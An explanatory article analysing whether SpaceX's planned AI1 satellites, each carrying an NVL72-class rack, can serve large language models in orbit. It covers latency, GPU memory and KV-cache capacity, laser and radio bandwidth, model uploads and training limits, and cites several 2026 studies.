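GPUs that share a model have to exchange results in every layer, and each layer has to wait for the one before. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates how distance affects this process when each satellite carries one NVL72, as in Starmind. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba with 94 layers. If two satellites divided the work within each layer, data would cross between them 188 times for every token.

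| Distance | Travel time per token | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, inside a rack | 0.001 ms | no practical limit |
| 8 km | 5 ms | 200 |
| 100 km | 63 ms | 16 |
| 131 km | 82 ms | 12 |

Switches inside the rack add some delay, just as they do on the ground. Each Rubin GPU's wired connection to the rest of its rack also carries roughly a hundred times as much data as a Starlink laser. NVIDIA now lists that connection at 3 TB a second, down from the 3.6 TB it gave earlier.

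### Does a large model fit?

An NVL72 rack on the ground has 20.7 TB of GPU memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1 TB, or about 5 percent of that memory. Kyber Galaxy has the same number of Rubin GPUs as the NVL72 and the same peak speed, so it probably has the same amount of GPU memory.

Most of the remaining space would go to users. A model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, and consults the cache at each step. In a benchmark that Troch and colleagues use, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt to Qwen3-235B takes 12.6 GB. At that rate, one rack could hold:

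| Model | Memory left for caches | Conversations of 32,000 tokens | Conversations of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one copy | 19.7 TB | 1,560 | 51 |
| 1 trillion parameters, nine copies | 11.7 TB | 930 | 30 |
| 10 trillion parameters, one copy | 10.7 TB | 850 | 27 |

These are upper limits, because software and temporary results also need memory. Running nine copies of the model, each on its own group of eight GPUs, would keep an error on one GPU from stopping the whole rack, but the extra copies would use memory that could otherwise hold about 600 conversations.

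A model's cache size depends more on its design than on its number of parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but compresses its cache to less than a fifth as much per token, so the rack could hold more than five times as many of its conversations. The rack's ordinary processors also have up to 54 TB of slower memory, where software could keep the caches of users who have paused.

AI1's memory would shrink as its GPUs failed. If 56 GPUs still worked after five years, the satellite would have 16 TB, plenty for a trillion-parameter model.

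### Memory sets the pace

To write the next token for every user, the GPUs have to read the model's parameters and all the caches, which total 20.7 TB. At the rack's full memory speed of 1,400 TB a second, this takes about 15 milliseconds, so each of 1,560 users could receive at most 68 tokens a second. The total for all users would be about 105,000 tokens a second. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does, the arithmetic would need only a percent or two of the GPUs' peak computing speed.

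Van Berkel also finds that memory, not the network, limits inference on a single satellite, so a satellite should perform about as well as an equivalent rack on the ground. Troch and colleagues say that arithmetic, rather than memory, usually limits prefill, but they don't identify the network as the bottleneck either.

Van Berkel's favorable view of inference in orbit depends on each job staying on one satellite. Van Berkel estimates that a trillion-parameter service with eight copies of the model would currently need a handful of racks, but expects more efficient chips to let one satellite do the work. Memory would not prevent this, because a Rubin rack could hold all eight copies with more than 12 TB to spare. SpaceX could also put the copies on different satellites.

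### Work that strains a single satellite

Operators on the ground often spread inference over several racks even when the model fits in one. Prefill and decode make different demands on the hardware, so running them on separate machines can keep both sets busier. The prefill machines must then send the KV cache to the decode machines once per request. Troch and colleagues estimate that this transfer would account for 24 to 31 percent of the wait for the first token over a 100 Gb/s laser, but only 4 to 6 percent at 800 Gb/s. Distance adds little to the wait, just over 3 milliseconds at a separation of 1,000 km.

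Starmind could use this method if its lasers are fast enough. *AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator for AI services in orbit, reports that Starlink's lasers reach up to 200 Gb/s and that the V3 design specifies 400 Gb/s. SpaceX's Starmind page does not give a speed for AI1's lasers.

Another method divides the work within each layer, which causes the 188 crossings per token. Troch and colleagues find that the satellites must be within about 1 to 3 km of each other to generate 100 tokens a second while spending no more than a tenth of the time on communication. SpaceX plans to space its satellites 8 km or more apart, which is too far.

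A model too big for one rack (more than about 20 trillion parameters at one byte each) would be easier to accommodate. Guo and colleagues simulate four satellites that each hold a quarter of a model's layers. Each token crosses between satellites only a few times, so even with the satellites 131 km apart, the travel time would be about 2 milliseconds per token.

Very long prompts strain memory instead. About 50 conversations of a million tokens each would fill the rack's memory, compared with 1,560 conversations of 32,000 tokens. A satellite devoted to such long prompts would serve few people for its mass and power.

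AI agents carry out tasks by repeatedly using software tools, and each request to a tool or database on the ground adds a trip down and back. If an agent makes 100 such requests, one after another, and each round trip takes a tenth of a second, the trips add 10 seconds in total. That delay hardly matters if the model writes 200 tokens between requests, because the whole task takes about five minutes. If the model writes only 20, the delay makes the task about a third longer.

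Running the tools on the satellite avoids these trips. An NVL72 includes 36 of NVIDIA's Vera processors, which NVIDIA promotes for running code and tools between an agent's calls to the model. Running tools on board suits a program that the agent has just written. It is less useful when the agent needs a company's live database, which would stay on the ground, or a large collection of code, which the satellite would first have to download.

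### From the user to AI1 and back

A request would start on a phone or computer and travel over the internet to a Starlink ground station, or go directly to a Starlink satellite from a customer's dish. The satellite would receive it by radio and pass it by laser, through other satellites if necessary, to an AI1 with the right model and spare capacity. The answer would return the same way, token by token.

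The relay is necessary because satellites move fast. Guo and colleagues calculate that a satellite at 550 km stays in a ground station's view for only about 4.5 minutes when it passes overhead. Without a relay, a user could lose the connection in the middle of a conversation.

Light takes 2 milliseconds to travel 600 km straight up and 33 milliseconds to cover 10,000 km. Troch and colleagues calculate the round trip for several routes to a dawn-dusk satellite at 650 km, counting only travel time:

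| Route | Round trip |
|---|---|
| User under the orbit, through a relay satellite | 5.4 ms |
| User 10,000 km from the orbit, through laser links | 80 ms |
| User 10,000 km from the orbit, through fiber to a ground station beneath it | 150 ms |
| Any user, through a geostationary satellite | 520 ms |

The distance between a user and the orbit changes with the time of day. A dawn-dusk orbit passes near places where the Sun is rising or setting. At noon or midnight on the equator, the orbit's nearest point is a quarter of the way around the world. The distance is smaller at higher latitudes because the orbit passes close to the poles. At noon in London it would be about 4,300 km, giving a round trip of a little under 40 milliseconds.

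These figures assume that a satellite at the nearest point of the orbit handles the request. For a long conversation, it may be better to keep using the satellite that already holds the cache, even after it has moved on. At worst, that satellite would be on the far side of the world, with a round trip of about 150 milliseconds. Another satellite could take over, but it would need a copy of the cache. For a 32,000-token conversation, sending that copy over a 100 Gb/s link takes about a second. Guo and colleagues' simulator can model the same choice, moving a cache only if that should take less time than rebuilding it.

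SpaceX's 30-degree orbits would bring satellites closer to users at midday, especially in the tropics. But a satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend up to 36 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. Troch and colleagues cite an estimate that the batteries and extra solar panels needed to keep computing in the dark can make up about a third of the mass of the satellite's components. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would therefore have to carry much more weight or leave their GPUs idle for part of every orbit.

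### Is that low latency?

Real networks add switching, queuing and sharing of the radio channel to the time the signal spends traveling. SpaceX reports a median latency of about 25 milliseconds for Starlink's internet service, according to ABI Research's analysis *SpaceX's IPO*. Light takes 7 to 11 milliseconds to go up to a satellite, down to a ground station and back, so the rest of the system adds roughly 15. With the same added delay, a user under AI1's orbit would wait about 20 milliseconds for the round trip, and one 10,000 km away would wait about 95.

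This delay is short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Troch and colleagues' percentages for sending the cache imply a wait of roughly one to four seconds for the first token, depending on prompt length. A 500-token answer at 68 tokens a second then takes about another seven seconds. The trip to orbit delays the start of the answer but does not slow the words that follow, as long as the delay stays steady.

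SpaceX's "low-latency" claim is therefore reasonable for chatbots and for work that can wait, such as summarizing documents overnight. It is also fair when the comparison is with geostationary satellites. But a round trip through fiber to a data center 500 km away takes only about 7 milliseconds, so AI1 would rarely be faster for someone with a data center nearby. Forethought puts the latency from low orbit to the ground at a few milliseconds, which is right only when a satellite is nearly overhead.

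SpaceX calls the sun-synchronous orbit "low-latency", although that orbit lengthens the route for midday users. An extra tenth of a second would be noticeable in spoken conversation and could be too long for a robot that relies on a remote model to react to its surroundings.

### Sending answers down and models up

Text needs little bandwidth. A token of English is about four bytes, so 105,000 tokens a second come to 3.4 megabits per second (Mb/s). Software often wraps each token in a few hundred bytes of addressing and formatting, which could raise the total to about 250 Mb/s. That is close to the median download speed of a single Starlink customer (225 Mb/s, according to ABI Research) and 0.25% of the capacity of a 100 Gb/s laser link.

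A full constellation of a million satellites would send 250 terabits of wrapped text a second, or 3.4 terabits if SpaceX stripped out the formatting and restored it on the ground. SpaceX designs each Starlink V3 satellite to send more than 1 terabit a second to the ground, so sending 250 terabits would take the full capacity of up to 250 of them. Even compressed video would need similar capacity, since one high-definition stream from each GPU, at 5 Mb/s, comes to 360 Mb/s per satellite.

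Loading a model onto a satellite takes far more data than answering questions with it. Sending 1 TB to one satellite over a 100 Gb/s link takes 80 seconds, so sending it to a million satellites one at a time over a single link would take two and a half years.

SpaceX could avoid this by sending the model up once and having satellites forward the data to their neighbors as they receive it. In principle, a whole plane of 5,565 satellites could receive a 1 TB model in under two minutes if nothing else used the links. At a tenth of the links' capacity, the transfer would take about 13 minutes. The GPUs have enough memory to keep answering requests with the old model while the new one loads. SpaceX could also load a model before launch and keep a clean copy on board, so that a restart would not require another download.

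### Lasers, radio and clouds

An AI1 satellite can serve users only while at least one of its laser links works. SpaceX told the FCC in March that it would use the backup radio links only "temporarily and sporadically", to troubleshoot faulty lasers.

Laser links can fail without permanent damage. Guo and colleagues note that vibration from the spinning wheels that turn a satellite can push a beam off target, and that a particle strike can cut power to the communications equipment. Links to Starlink satellites in different orbits will also break routinely, and each new link takes time to aim. Spare laser terminals and alternative routes would help. If part of a text answer is lost, the satellite can resend it almost instantly, so the loss matters little.

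The last step, from Starlink to the ground, uses radio. BCG, a management consultancy, puts today's radio links between satellites and the ground at 1 to 10 Gb/s. A 10 Gb/s link could carry the wrapped text of about 40 AI1 satellites, but uploading a 1 TB model through it would take more than 13 minutes. Starlink has many such links, but AI1 would share them with internet customers. Most AI traffic could enter and leave through ground stations on the fiber network, so SpaceX could route it away from crowded areas.

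A laser straight to the ground would be faster. BCG reports speeds above 200 Gb/s for optical links but warns that they are sensitive to the atmosphere. Thick cloud blocks the beam, while radio passes through cloud fairly well and weakens mainly in heavy rain. An operator can reduce outages by building ground stations in places with different weather. If four sites were each cloudy 30 percent of the time, independently, all four would be cloudy at once less than 1 percent of the time. SpaceX's plan to send results through Starlink avoids the problem but depends on Starlink's radio capacity.

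### What SpaceX has said about training

SpaceX does not mention training on its Starmind page. When it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, Musk predicted that cheap computing in orbit would help companies train their models at greater speed and scale. He did not explain how satellites would exchange data fast enough for training. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Starcloud was the first company to train a language model in orbit.

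SpaceX is still expanding its computing capacity on the ground. According to NVIDIA's August announcement, SpaceX's AI division is building toward gigawatts of computing for its Grok models, and Starmind is an extension of the same technology. This suggests that SpaceX will keep training its largest models in ordinary data centers for now.

One satellite could still do some useful training by itself. At van Berkel's 12 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 12 TB of memory, which fits in the rack. At van Berkel's computing speeds, adapting an existing model with 10 billion tokens of new text would take about three days. Training the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 11 years, over twice the satellite's likely life.

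Satellites could also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so each satellite can do it alone and send the text to a data center on the ground. That data center would update the model and send back the new parameters.
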